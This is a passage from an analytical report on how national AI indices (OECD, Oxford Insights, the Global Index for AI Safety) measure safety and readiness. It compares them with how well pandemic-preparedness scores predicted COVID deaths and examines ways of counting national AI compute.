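One half of the Recommendation sets out principles for trustworthy AI, including one on robustness, security and safety. The other half makes five recommendations to governments: to invest in research, build up the data and computing that AI needs, create a suitable policy environment, prepare workers and cooperate internationally. The OECD describes the index as focusing on these five recommendations. Safety can still count under policy or international cooperation, but those headings also cover other aims. A government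 could presumably do well on research, computing and skills with few safeguards.

The OECD's web page *AI Risk & Accountability* calls the index a measurement framework on "Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence". This label may mislead some readers, because many people would take "trustworthy" to mean safe.

The OECD calculated results for 2023 and 2024 and checked how robust they were. НРАТ (2026), Ukraine's national repository of academic texts, reports large differences between countries and between the parts of the index. An official should therefore look at the policy results before the total, since two countries with similar totals may have scored quite differently on the parts.

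### Oxford Insights: safety within Resilience

Oxford Insights' *Government AI Readiness Index 2025* (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026) covers 195 countries, far more than Stanford's tool. It rates them on 69 indicators in six pillars: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. The United States ranks first, followed by France, Britain, the Netherlands and South Korea.

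Earlier editions rated how ready governments were to use AI in public services and gave security very little weight. Puerta Pereira lists the indicators of the 2024 edition, which included one for general cybersecurity. It was one of five indicators in its group, which was one of four groups in one of three pillars. With equal weights at each level, cybersecurity made up 1/5 × 1/4 × 1/3 of the total, or 1.7%.

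The Resilience pillar in the new edition improves on that. It covers how well a government manages the social, economic and environmental effects of widespread AI use, including how it monitors and prepares for new risks to national safety and security. But because the pillar combines these topics, a good policy on jobs or energy use can offset poor preparation for an attack in the score.

The pillar also seems to record readiness, such as strategy documents and memberships, more than action, such as finding or stopping dangerous systems. In their chapter on sub-Saharan Africa, Iida and colleagues report that 13 countries commit in their AI strategies to monitoring risks, but only four strategies include a detailed method for assessing them. Kenya is the region's only member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, they report.

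Resilience appears to carry less than a sixth of the weight in the 2025 ranking. Denmark has the highest Resilience score in the world, at 90.01. A plain average of the six pillar scores would put Denmark fifth overall and China 12th, but the published ranking puts China eighth and Denmark 11th. China beats Denmark only on infrastructure and on development and diffusion. The ranking must therefore give more weight to at least one of those two pillars than to at least one of the pillars where Denmark is ahead (governance, public sector adoption and Resilience).

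### The United Arab Emirates and Kenya

The published scores of two countries show how little the total can reveal about Resilience.

| | United Arab Emirates | Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rank | 19th | 68th |
| Policy capacity | 73.00 | 69.00 |
| Governance | 72.50 | 70.63 |
| AI infrastructure | 73.77 | 39.17 |
| Public sector adoption | 97.27 | 62.14 |
| Development and diffusion | 57.34 | 35.48 |
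| Resilience | 43.15 | 70.74 |

Kenya and the Emirates are nearly level on policy and governance, but the Emirates rank 49 places higher overall because they have more computing power, a government that uses AI heavily and a larger AI industry. On Resilience, Kenya ranks 18th in the world and the Emirates rank around 80th. The Emirates score best on government use of AI, but this heavy use also means that more people are affected when the systems fail.

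The same country did well on Stanford's measures too, ranking fifth for 2023. Fattorini and colleagues attribute this mainly to investment, but also to an inflow of AI workers, new AI models and fast internet.

Kenya's higher Resilience score is not good evidence that it protects its people from AI failures much better than the Emirates do. Libya, after years of civil conflict, also beats the Emirates on Resilience, with 47.61, even though it scores 2.09 out of 100 on public sector adoption. It is hard to believe that Libya would cope better with a serious AI failure, so the pillar probably measures something besides protection. The comparison does show that a country can score higher than another in total but lower on Resilience.

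Among the 20 highest-ranked countries, the correlation between overall rank and Resilience rank is only 0.50. The United States is first overall and ninth on Resilience. The Netherlands is fourth overall but 15th of the 20 on Resilience, and Austria is 20th overall but eighth on Resilience. Officials therefore can't infer much about a country's Resilience score, let alone its safeguards, from its presence in the top 20.

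### How closely do rankings follow income?

Rich countries generally do well in these tables. Al Majalla's *The global AI race heats up* notes that India is the only lower-middle-income country in the top 30 of Stanford's 2025 ranking. *The Oxford Insights Government AI Readiness Index (GARI)* (2025), a study with Iraq as its example, reports that high-income countries were far ahead of upper-middle-income countries on the technology pillar of Oxford's 2023 edition. In some cases that gap was larger than the gaps between all the other income groups combined.

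Nobody appears to have published a correlation between income per head and any of these three rankings. The closest evidence is indirect and concerns a similar composite, the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.90 across 117 countries between the IMF index and its own measure of countries' exposure to AI. The correlation falls to 0.42 after the study removes the part of the relationship that both measures share with GDP.

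These two numbers are enough to work out roughly how closely the IMF index must follow GDP. Suppose *r* is the original correlation and *p* is what remains after removing GDP. If *p* is an ordinary partial correlation, the correlation between GDP and the IMF index must be at least:

√((r² − p²) ÷ (1 − p²))

For the whole index this is √((0.899² − 0.417²) ÷ (1 − 0.417²)), or about 0.88. The last column below repeats the calculation for two parts of the index.

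| IMF index | Correlation with AI exposure | After removing GDP | Implied minimum correlation with GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole index | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| Innovation and economic integration | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.75 |
| Regulation and ethics | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.81 |

A correlation of 0.88 or more is very high, and the regulation part fits the pattern too. As Puerta Pereira shows, that part measures how well the law adapts to digital business, how effective the government is and how far citizens can hold it to account. Rich countries tend to do well on all three. Because the regulation part contains no AI safeguards, the result is good evidence that a general readiness index follows national income, but much weaker evidence that protection from AI does.

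AI use also tends to rise with a country's income. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.83 between GDP per head and the share of people who use AI. A ranking that gives credit for adoption will therefore tend to place richer countries higher, even if none of its indicators measures wealth directly.

One remedy is to compare each country's score with the score expected for its level of development. *RADAR* (2026), which rates how accessible governments are to AI systems, predicts each country's score from the United Nations' index of digital government and subtracts the prediction from the actual score. Ghana, Togo and Tanzania score well above their predictions, while Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates score below theirs.

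The same calculation with income in place of the UN index would identify governments that do a lot for safety with little money. This would help find policies worth copying, but it would be a poor measure of how well protected people are, because a regulator can do well for its budget and still leave hospital patients at risk.

### What the makers intended

The makers can reply that they never set out to rate security, and for Stanford this is a fair defence. Its tool measures vibrancy, meaning activity, and a country with a lot of AI activity may be safe or unsafe. Puerta Pereira also classes the Stanford tool and the Oxford index as measures of AI development and adoption, not governance.

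But Stanford has also encouraged broader readings. It announced the 2024 edition under the headline *Global AI Power Rankings*, and a Stanford HAI press release recommended the tool as a guide to policy decisions. A TechRepublic article, *Stanford Report*, then presented the results as the "Top 10 countries for AI readiness". Al Majalla went further, linking high scores to dominance in defence and energy and to setting the standards that other countries must follow.

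Oxford Insights has a weaker defence than Stanford because the purpose of its index has changed. Until 2024, it could fairly say that the index only measured readiness for public services. The new edition rates how far a government can use AI to benefit the public. Iida and colleagues say that this includes reducing harm, and that their measures capture whether countries achieve good results while protecting national security. Context.ph (2026) was therefore close to the intended meaning when it read the Philippines' Resilience score of 56.62 as "moderate preparedness to manage AI-related risks". The problem is mostly that the Resilience pillar combines those risks with jobs and the environment.

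Iida and colleagues say that national governments, UNESCO and the G20 treat the Oxford index as a key benchmark of AI progress. Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness* reported Egypt's overall rank along with its Resilience score, the highest in the Arab region. None of this coverage explicitly calls a ranking a security rating, and there is little sign that governments do. The more common mistake is to treat readiness, power and preparedness for risk as the same thing.

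The press also reported ranks that were later corrected. In December 2025, *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index* (Cruz, 2025) put the Philippines 49th, seven places behind Indonesia. Oxford Insights then found that it had published incorrect scores and replaced them in January. The corrected table puts the Philippines 43rd, ahead of Indonesia at 46th, and moves China from sixth to eighth.

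Comparisons between editions are also risky. Iida and colleagues report that China rose from 23rd in 2024 to eighth in 2025, but they changed both the question and the indicators between the two editions. AI Spectrum India highlights India's climb from seventh to third in Stanford's ranking, although India was fourth in the previous edition. The seventh place presumably comes from recalculating the earlier year with the new indicators.

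## The Global Index for AI Safety of 2025

The general rankings have no separate category for safety, but one index covers only safety. On 7 February 2025, eleven researchers led by Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, published the *Global Index for AI Safety*, which scores 40 countries on a 100-point scale. The United States came first with 76.0, Britain second with 74.6 and China third with 72.7. No second edition seems to have followed, so the scores describe early 2025.

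Zeng also heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and a national science programme and the city of Beijing paid for the work. Despite these ties, the index doesn't seem to flatter China, which it ranks third behind the United States and Britain. The team also writes that it doesn't want to sort countries into "paragons or laggards". The index's more serious problems come from what the team chose to count.

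The safety index grew out of the AGILE Index, the same team's broader rating of AI governance. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2024* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) rated 14 countries on the principle that "the level of governance should match the level of development". *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) extended the rating to 40 countries and 43 indicators. One of its four pillars measures AI research, infrastructure and industry, so a country can raise its governance score just by having more AI.

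The findings under another AGILE pillar, "AI Governance Effectiveness", concern matters such as public trust in AI, the share of women among AI researchers, the openness of models and the share of AI papers that deal with governance. A country could improve on all of these without preventing any harm, so despite its title the pillar does not provide the outcome measure that officials lack. High-income countries average 43 on this pillar and other countries 46, partly because people in poorer countries view AI more favourably.

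The two indices also have different leaders. China overtook the United States in the AGILE Index in July 2025. Zeng and colleagues attribute this mainly to a more lenient American policy, citing the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI safety as an example. President Trump had revoked that order 18 days before the safety index ranked the United States first, but the safety index doesn't list the order among American safeguards, so the repeal didn't lower the American score.

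### Six pillars, twelve dimensions

| Pillar | Dimensions | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Governance environment | Cybersecurity | Global Cybersecurity Index 2024, from the UN's telecommunications agency |
| | AI safety incidents | OECD AI Incidents Monitor |
| National institutions | AI safety institutes, networks, laboratories and consortiums | The team's search of public information |
| Governance instruments | Laws and regulations | The team's search of public information |
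| | Technical and policy frameworks | The team's search of public information |
| Research | Papers | DBLP |
| | Patents | World Intellectual Property Organization |
| International participation | Government, industry, and academia and civil society (three dimensions) | Ten declarations, commitments and meetings |
| Existential safety | Government strategy | The team's own assessment |
| | Company strategy | Grades from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit |

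Almost everything in the table is an input, a document or a membership. No dimension counts the models an institute tested, the faults it found or the products a regulator stopped. The incidents dimension comes closest to measuring an outcome, and countries with fewer recorded incidents score higher on it.

Papers and patents make up the whole research pillar. The team found the patents by searching for phrases such as "AI safety" and "AI security". A patent on a safeguard doesn't show that any product uses it, and may even slow its spread, because the owner can stop others from using it. Levy Yeyati (2025) similarly argues that AI readiness indices in general reward patents and formal strategies while overlooking how countries use AI and adapt their governance.

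The participation pillar's criteria are also loose. One of its ten activities is the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, an open letter that individual researchers and executives signed, so a professor who signed it in a private capacity raised her country's score. The letter is the only activity listed for ten of the 40 countries, including Russia, Sweden and South Africa.

The existential safety pillar covers risks that could end or permanently cripple human civilisation. Government strategy makes up 60% of the pillar, and the team gave all 40 governments zero for it because it found no such strategy. This finding is useful, but it doesn't help compare countries. The other 40% depends on company grades, and only the United States, Britain and China have a graded company. The remaining 37 countries apparently get zero for the whole pillar, however well they might handle a foreign company's model.

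Britain's D is the grade given to Google DeepMind, which is based in London but has an American owner. The team doesn't explain how it converted letter grades into points. On the usual American scale, where an A is worth four points and a D is worth one, a D would earn a quarter of the marks. If the six pillars count equally, the D adds about 1.7 points to Britain's total, which is almost all of its 1.9-point lead over China.

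### The drop after twelfth place

The Netherlands ranks 12th with 40.2 points, and Argentina ranks 13th with 27.9. This gap of 12.3 points is slightly larger than the one between Argentina and Peru, which is last with 15.8. Scores below 12th place are so close that the ranks mean little. Only three points separate 13th place from 24th.

The index's own lists explain most of the drop:

| Rank | Country | Score | National institution | Law | Framework | International activities, out of 10 |
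|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States | 76.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 10 |
| 2 | Britain | 74.6 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| 3 | China | 72.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 7 |
| 4 | South Korea | 70.3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 7 |
| 5 | Japan | 66.6 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6 |
| 6 | Singapore | 65.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 8 |
| 7 | Canada | 60.1 | Yes | Yes | No | 9 |
| 8 | France | 54.5 | Yes | No | Yes | 7 |
| 9 | Germany | 49.4 | No | Yes | Yes | 5 |
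| 10 | Australia | 49.3 | No | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| 11 | Saudi Arabia | 43.9 | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| 12 | Netherlands | 40.2 | No | No | Yes | 5 |
| 13 | Argentina | 27.9 | Yes | No | No | 0 |
| 14 | Italy | 27.7 | No | No | No | 4 |

The top six countries have an institution, a law and a framework. The next two have an institution and either a law or a framework, and the three after them have a law and a framework but no institution. So the score works much like a checklist, and it drops where countries start to lack items on it.

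A single tick can change a country's score a lot. The team's table of methods gives no weights for the pillars, but if they count equally, each is worth up to 16.7 points. The institutions pillar has only one dimension, so one institute could earn a country as many points as all its papers and patents together. If Peru announced an institute and got full marks for it, it would rise from last place to 13th, with 32.5 points.

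The checklist also explains some odd results, such as Norway's rank of 28th. Norway leads the responsible AI index by Adeleke and colleagues, where the United States and China rank far lower. The two indices cover different subjects in different years, and Norway may well have better rights protections than safety testing. But an official who used one index as a guide to protection would reach nearly the opposite conclusions about these three countries from an official who used the other.

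The index's top rankings are defensible. Britain and the United States had set up institutes that test advanced models, and Britain's listed framework, Inspect, is a tool for running such tests. But the team gave credit for institutions and laws based largely on their names.

### Laws that don't mention AI

None of the 14 laws and bills on the list has AI in its title. Most are cybersecurity or cybercrime laws, and the British and Australian entries are online safety acts. The American entry is a 2015 bill on sharing information about cyber threats. Canada's is a cybersecurity bill that lapsed when the government ended the parliamentary session, a month before the index came out. The team admits that most of these laws are about cybersecurity and information security, but a country still gets credit for them on top of its separate cybersecurity score.

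The list also omits some laws that deal with AI. South Korea's parliament passed a general AI law in December 2024, but the Korean entry is a cybersecurity bill. The biggest omission is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Its first bans applied from 2 February 2025, five days before the index appeared, yet the list shows no law for twelve EU members, including France and the Netherlands.

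Seven of the last ten countries in the ranking belong to the EU. Because the index leaves out the AI Act, these members look less protected than countries with an old cybercrime act. Under equal weights, full marks for a law would add 8.3 points. Finland, now 34th, would rise from 20.0 to 28.3 points, above Argentina's present score.

The index also contains smaller errors. The text lists New Zealand as one of nine countries with both a law and a framework, but the appendix lists no law for New Zealand. The appendix lists both for Singapore, which the text leaves out.

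### Argentina's police unit

The index's lists include no law, framework or international activity for Argentina. The country ranks 13th largely because of its one listed institution, the Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security (UIAAS, from its Spanish initials). The index presents this unit as an example of the "diverse approaches" countries take to building institutions for AI safety research.

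The unit's founding document describes something else. The Ministerio de Seguridad's *Resolución 710/2024* (2024) created it in July 2024 to prevent, detect, investigate and prosecute crime by using AI. The director of the ministry's cybercrime department heads it, and the federal police and security forces supply its members. It has eleven functions, which include:

- patrolling social media, websites and the dark web
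- using facial recognition on live camera footage to find wanted people
- predicting future crimes from past ones
- building profiles of suspects
- monitoring social media to foresee disturbances
- flying drones over large areas and using robots to defuse bombs

None of the listed functions involves testing an AI system, investigating an AI failure or protecting a model from theft. The closest is detecting cyberattacks, which could protect AI systems along with every other computer on a network. According to the resolution, the measure involves no spending.

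The mistake is probably partly due to the Spanish word *seguridad*, which means both safety and security. Argentina's Ministry of Security is in charge of the federal police. The index's source for the unit is a government news item about new tools for fighting cybercrime, so anyone who opened it would have had reason to suspect the error.

It's also unclear how much the unit does. Amnesty International's *Sensing the Surveillance State* (2026) describes two freedom of information requests to the ministry. In June 2025 the ministry replied that it was still drawing up the unit's internal rules. In February 2026 it replied that four of the five federal forces "have no active systems or records" relating to the unit. The fifth, the Federal Police, may run some of the work. Amnesty International campaigns against this kind of surveillance, but the quotation comes from the ministry's reply.

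If the unit becomes active, it may add to the risks that a safety index should cover. A faulty facial match can lead to the arrest of the wrong person, and Amnesty International found no mention of outside oversight or human rights assessments in the resolution. In principle, the same unit could raise Argentina's score in this index and lower it in the responsible AI index, which penalises unacceptable government uses of AI.

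Argentina would fall a long way without the unit. Assuming equal weights and full marks for the unit, the rest of Argentina's score is 11.2 points, below Peru's. The team may have given the unit less than full marks, but Argentina would still come last without that credit if the unit received more than about 73% of the available marks.

### How Saudi Arabia's share grew

News reports can also misstate the index's figures. Saudi Arabia came 11th, and Economy Middle East's *Saudi Arabia ranks first regionally, 11th globally in AI safety* reported that the kingdom contributed 8.3% of all AI safety research published worldwide. In the index, 8.3% is the share of Saudi Arabia's own AI papers that deal with safety.

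Saudi Arabia produced 217 of the about 33,100 safety papers from all 40 countries, or 0.7%. The article therefore overstated the kingdom's contribution almost thirteenfold. If the claim were true, Saudi researchers would have written about 2,750 papers, the third most in the world and well ahead of Germany's 1,816.

The error may not have started with the journalist. Economy Middle East lists the research share among the reasons Saudi Arabia itself gave for its rank, after the Saudi data and AI authority attended a conference session in Paris. The article also repeats the list of nine countries with both a law and a framework, including the mistake about New Zealand.

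The article's other claim, that Saudi Arabia has a "robust and comprehensive governance framework", has little support in the index. The listed law is a 2007 anti-cybercrime act. The listed framework links to the website of SAIF CHECK, apparently a private company that assesses AI models. If the team had rejected both entries, Saudi Arabia could have lost up to 16.7 points and dropped to 27.2, among the many countries below the gap.

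ABBL, the Luxembourg bankers' association, put a summary of the index online that ends with an offer to "condense this into a short web teaser". Someone had evidently pasted in a chatbot's answer without deleting the last line. The summary is accurate, but it leaves out how the team built the scores, and a busy reader is unlikely to check the original.

### Do such scores predict anything?

An index with odd components, such as Argentina's police unit, might still be useful if countries with high scores later suffered less harm from AI. Nobody appears to have tested an AI index in this way. The closest comparison is a test of the Global Health Security Index, which rated how well 195 countries could prevent, detect and respond to disease outbreaks. That index was published in late 2019, just before COVID-19.

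The Nuclear Threat Initiative (an American non-profit), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit produced the 2019 Global Health Security Index. They used 140 questions in six categories, far more detail than the AI safety index has. The average country scored 40.2 out of 100.

In *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) compared the index with the pandemic performance of 36 OECD countries up to 15 May 2020. They ranked the countries on cases per million people, deaths per million, tests per thousand and the share of patients who had recovered, then averaged the four ranks.

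| Country | Preparedness rank, 2019 | Preparedness score | Performance rank among 36 countries, May 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 83.5 | 32 |
| Britain | 2 | 77.9 | 35 |
| Netherlands | 3 | 75.6 | 36 |
| Australia | 4 | 75.5 | 2 |
| Canada | 5 | 75.3 | 29 |
| South Korea | 9 | 70.2 | 3 |
| New Zealand | 35 | 54.0 | 1 |

The rank correlation was −0.41, which means that better-prepared countries tended to do worse, but the data were poor. The recovery rate supplied a quarter of each country's result, yet New Zealand's rate was 124%, which is impossible, and the Dutch rate was 0.35%, which must reflect missing records.

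Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, used a better design and still found no benefit. They first asked whether prepared countries detected the virus sooner. Among the 26 countries that reported a case by 20 February 2020, the volume of travel from infected Chinese cities explained about 63% of the variation in timing, excluding Nepal as an outlier. Adding the preparedness score explained very little more of the variation.

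They then looked at deaths up to 1 July 2020. Countries with higher scores had somewhat more deaths per million, with a correlation of 0.31. In a model with several other factors, the score did not predict deaths, but the share of people aged 65 or over did. Each additional percentage point in that share was associated with a death rate about 10% higher.

Age helped explain what had gone wrong in the early comparisons. Rich countries tend to have high preparedness scores and many old people, whom the virus was most likely to kill. They also test more and keep better death records, so they counted more of their deaths.

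### The 2023 reanalysis

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both problems in 183 countries. Instead of reported COVID deaths, they used estimates of excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, which are all deaths above the number expected in normal times. They then divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if people of each age had died of COVID at the American rate:

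mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ (American death rate at each age × number of people of that age, added up over all ages)

Two invented countries each have 10 million people and 30,000 excess deaths. If the American rate is 0.5 deaths per 1,000 among the young and 15 per 1,000 among the old, the expected number of deaths in a country with one million old people is 4,500 + 15,000 = 19,500, and its ratio of actual to expected deaths is 1.54. In a country with two million old people, the expected number is 4,000 + 30,000 = 34,000, and the ratio is 0.88. Their crude death rates are identical, but the older country has done much better for its age structure.

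Before this adjustment, the correlation between preparedness and excess deaths was 0.11, too weak to distinguish from zero. Afterwards it was −0.39, so better-prepared countries had lower ratios. When Ledesma and colleagues also adjusted for income per head, every five extra points of preparedness went with a ratio 0.21 lower. A 20-point difference would therefore go with a ratio 0.84 lower, which is quite large compared with the world average of 1.79. They mainly used the index's 2021 edition, but the pre-pandemic edition gave nearly the same result.

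The result is not secure, because it depends on the source of the death estimates. Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre. When they switched to estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, the relationship disappeared, with the coefficient changing from −0.21 to 0.07 and 0.01 respectively. They point out that those two sources rely more on reported COVID deaths, which badly understate the toll in countries with weak records. This is a reasonable defence, but where records are missing, researchers have to model the deaths, and a model that uses national characteristics related to preparedness could create part of the correlation by itself.

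The testers were not fully independent either. According to the GHS Index project's own account, they included staff of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the index. They did publish the results that were unfavorable to them.

Other work gives the index some support. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, tracked the major EU countries and Britain over time. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths per head (a correlation of 0.52). The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths. A briefing from PHCC, a public health centre in New Zealand, reports that a later test supports the index for countries and territories that are not islands. Islands could shut out the virus at the border, which may be why New Zealand did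 much better than expected from its score.

The preparedness score was probably an indicator of which countries would cope, but a weak one. A correlation of −0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the differences between countries. The United States, still the highest-scoring country, had only the 41st lowest mortality ratio among 57 high-income countries.

The parts of the index are more revealing than the total. In the 2023 analysis, the parts that looked most like pandemic safeguards were mostly weaker predictors of mortality than general government effectiveness. Government effectiveness had a correlation of −0.60 with the mortality ratio, compared with −0.27 for having an emergency plan, −0.12 for real-time disease surveillance and −0.03 for emergency response operations. Risk environment, the broader category that includes government effectiveness, was also the only category that still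 predicted lower mortality with the other two sets of death estimates.

### What carries over to AI

The recording problem would be at least as bad for AI. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* shows roughly how large it was for COVID-19. In reported figures 300 days into each country's epidemic, a 10% higher preparedness score was associated with a 3% higher death rate, a difference well within the margin of error. After correction for incomplete records, the associated death rate was 7% lower, and after a further correction for age, it was 10% lower. A researcher who compared AI safety scores with raw counts of AI incidents would risk repeating the mistake of 2020.

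Exposure carries over too, with AI use in place of age. A heavy user such as the United Arab Emirates could have more failures than a country with worse safeguards and hardly any AI. A fair comparison would need something like the mortality ratio:

harm ratio = recorded harm ÷ (harm rate for each use of AI in a reference country × amount of that use, added up over all uses)

An AI index should also improve on the predictions of a simpler measure. Researchers could first predict harm from government effectiveness alone, then check whether adding the AI score improves the prediction. If it doesn't, an official would learn no more from the twelve dimensions of AI safety than from a general rating of her government. The health results suggest that this is a real possibility.

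Much of the health test can't be copied for AI, though. Most countries have counted deaths for years, which gives a baseline for excess deaths. No country has a comparable record of harm from AI, or even an agreed unit for measuring harms as different as a wrong diagnosis and a stolen model. The pandemic also exposed nearly every country to the same virus within a few months, while AI harms occur at different times and in different forms.

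During the pandemic, each government had to run its own hospitals and lockdowns, but an AI company can fix a fault for its users in 100 countries with one update. Countries with very different safeguards would then suffer equally little harm, so even a valid national score would not predict how much harm a country suffers.

Finally, with only 40 countries, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.31 in either direction before researchers can confidently tell it from chance. An AI index that matched the health index's correlation of −0.39 would only slightly exceed that threshold. Researchers may do best to start with a single kind of harm that police and banks already record, such as fraud with cloned voices, and to use scores fixed before the results come in.

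## Compute: what chips and data centres show

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. The safety index leaves it out, but Stanford and Oxford Insights both count it, and some analysts see it as the foundation of national power in AI. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead.

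Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes most of the data in this field, so many figures that appear separate come from the same source.

### Chips, operations, megawatts and clusters

The simplest method is to count chips, but chips differ a lot in computing power. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's data, puts China at about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of its AI computing power. The average chip in China must be about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere, since (10 ÷ 18) ÷ (90 ÷ 82) is 0.51. The report attributes this gap to weaker chip models and American export controls.

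Researchers usually get around this by adding up peak operations per second, the most calculations that a chip can do under ideal conditions. They often give the result in H100-equivalents. The H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, peaks at roughly a thousand trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and a chip half as fast counts as half an H100. Peak figures don't account for how quickly chips exchange data or how many are idle.

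Electrical power is a third measure. Outsiders can often estimate it from planning documents or cooling equipment, but a country with less efficient chips scores higher for the same compute. Researchers can also estimate compute from power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes how this was done for OpenAI, using the company's annual power figures and the mix of chips that Nvidia sold.

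The crudest method is to count large clusters, which are groups of chips that work together. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, yet each would add one to its country's count. Stanford HAI counts the AI supercomputers that governments own or share with companies. China leads with 85, about twice as many as all of North America. But private companies own most of the world's large-scale AI compute, and Stanford HAI warns that its figures don't measure a country's total.

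Another Epoch AI dataset covers more than 60 very large AI data centres, and China has three of the top 60 (Liang 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*).

| What the dataset counts | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute by location, since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| New compute, first half of 2026 | 78% | not given | 何 |
| Performance of known AI clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | Epoch AI |
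| Data centres | 5,427 | less than a tenth of the US number | Stanford HAI |
| State-backed AI supercomputers, 2025 | 41 (North America) | 85 | Stanford HAI |

### What the datasets miss

Compute grows so fast that an undated figure is nearly useless. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. The dataset of large sites that Liang describes covers about 12 million, or 27% of deployed compute, which implies a world total of about 44 million. Both totals could be right for different dates, because at the growth rate Stanford HAI reports, 3.3 times a year, compute would grow from the first to the second in just under ten months. However, some of Liang's sites are still under construction, so the second total may be too high. The dataset also leaves out almost three quarters of the world's compute.

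The figures for China are the least certain. The US Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch AI's cluster data for China as a lower bound, because the data include only verified systems and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. The Federal Reserve also left China out of its chart of planned clusters.

The import data have a different weakness. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, as 何 explains, so customs records show where the chips go next, but they can lose track of them after that. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling, as Juniewicz argues, but customs records from different countries also disagree for more ordinary reasons.

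Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute. That puts China's total near 2 million, of which about 1.3 million were imported legally or made in China. The total would be 1.6 million with the low smuggling estimate and 2.9 million with the high one, or 9% to 17% of Stanford HAI's world total. Even the high figure excludes the foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent, because Epoch AI counted only chips that physically entered China.

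### One data centre, three countries

Suppose a Singaporean company owns a data centre in Malaysia with 10,000 H100 chips and rents all of it to an AI laboratory in Beijing.

| Method | Country that gets the credit |
|---|---|
| Location of the chips | Malaysia |
| Headquarters of the owner | Singapore |
| Headquarters of the user | China |
| Number of large clusters | Malaysia, for one cluster |
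| State-backed supercomputers | None |

An index maker can record the same compute as 10,000 chips, ten quintillion operations a second or roughly 14 megawatts, but with any of these units somebody still has to decide which country it belongs to.

Malaysia has power over the building, Singapore over the owner and China over the laboratory. A compute count assigns all the computing capacity to one of these countries, whether or not its government uses that power.

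Epoch AI has datasets for each approach. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) covers the largest American cloud companies, the developer xAI and Chinese customers, so the Singaporean owner would not appear by name. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute, so OpenAI would have very little in a count by owner. OpenAI's Stargate project has partnerships in countries including the United Arab Emirates, Norway and India, according to Stanford HAI.

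The United States has a similar share of compute by location and by ownership. It has 72% by location, and five American companies owned 71% at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates. For smaller countries, the two measures can differ greatly. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) maps 137 possible positions in the AI supply chain, from materials to finished models. Swiss companies are linked to nine of these positions, but activity in Switzerland accounts for only one. Vietnamese companies are linked to one, while activity in Vietnam accounts for four. Liu and Turobov add that neither kind of link establishes government control.

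### The American rule of 19 November 2026

American export controls used to restrict buying chips more tightly than renting them. Under May guidance from the Commerce Department's export control office (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), an exporter needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going. Epoch AI wrote in April that Chinese customers could generally use chips in foreign data centres legally, subject to some restrictions. So the Beijing laboratory could rent the 10,000 chips in Malaysia, but couldn't buy them without an American licence.

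A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 largely closed this gap. It is meant to stop companies from getting around limits on shipments by renting computers in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

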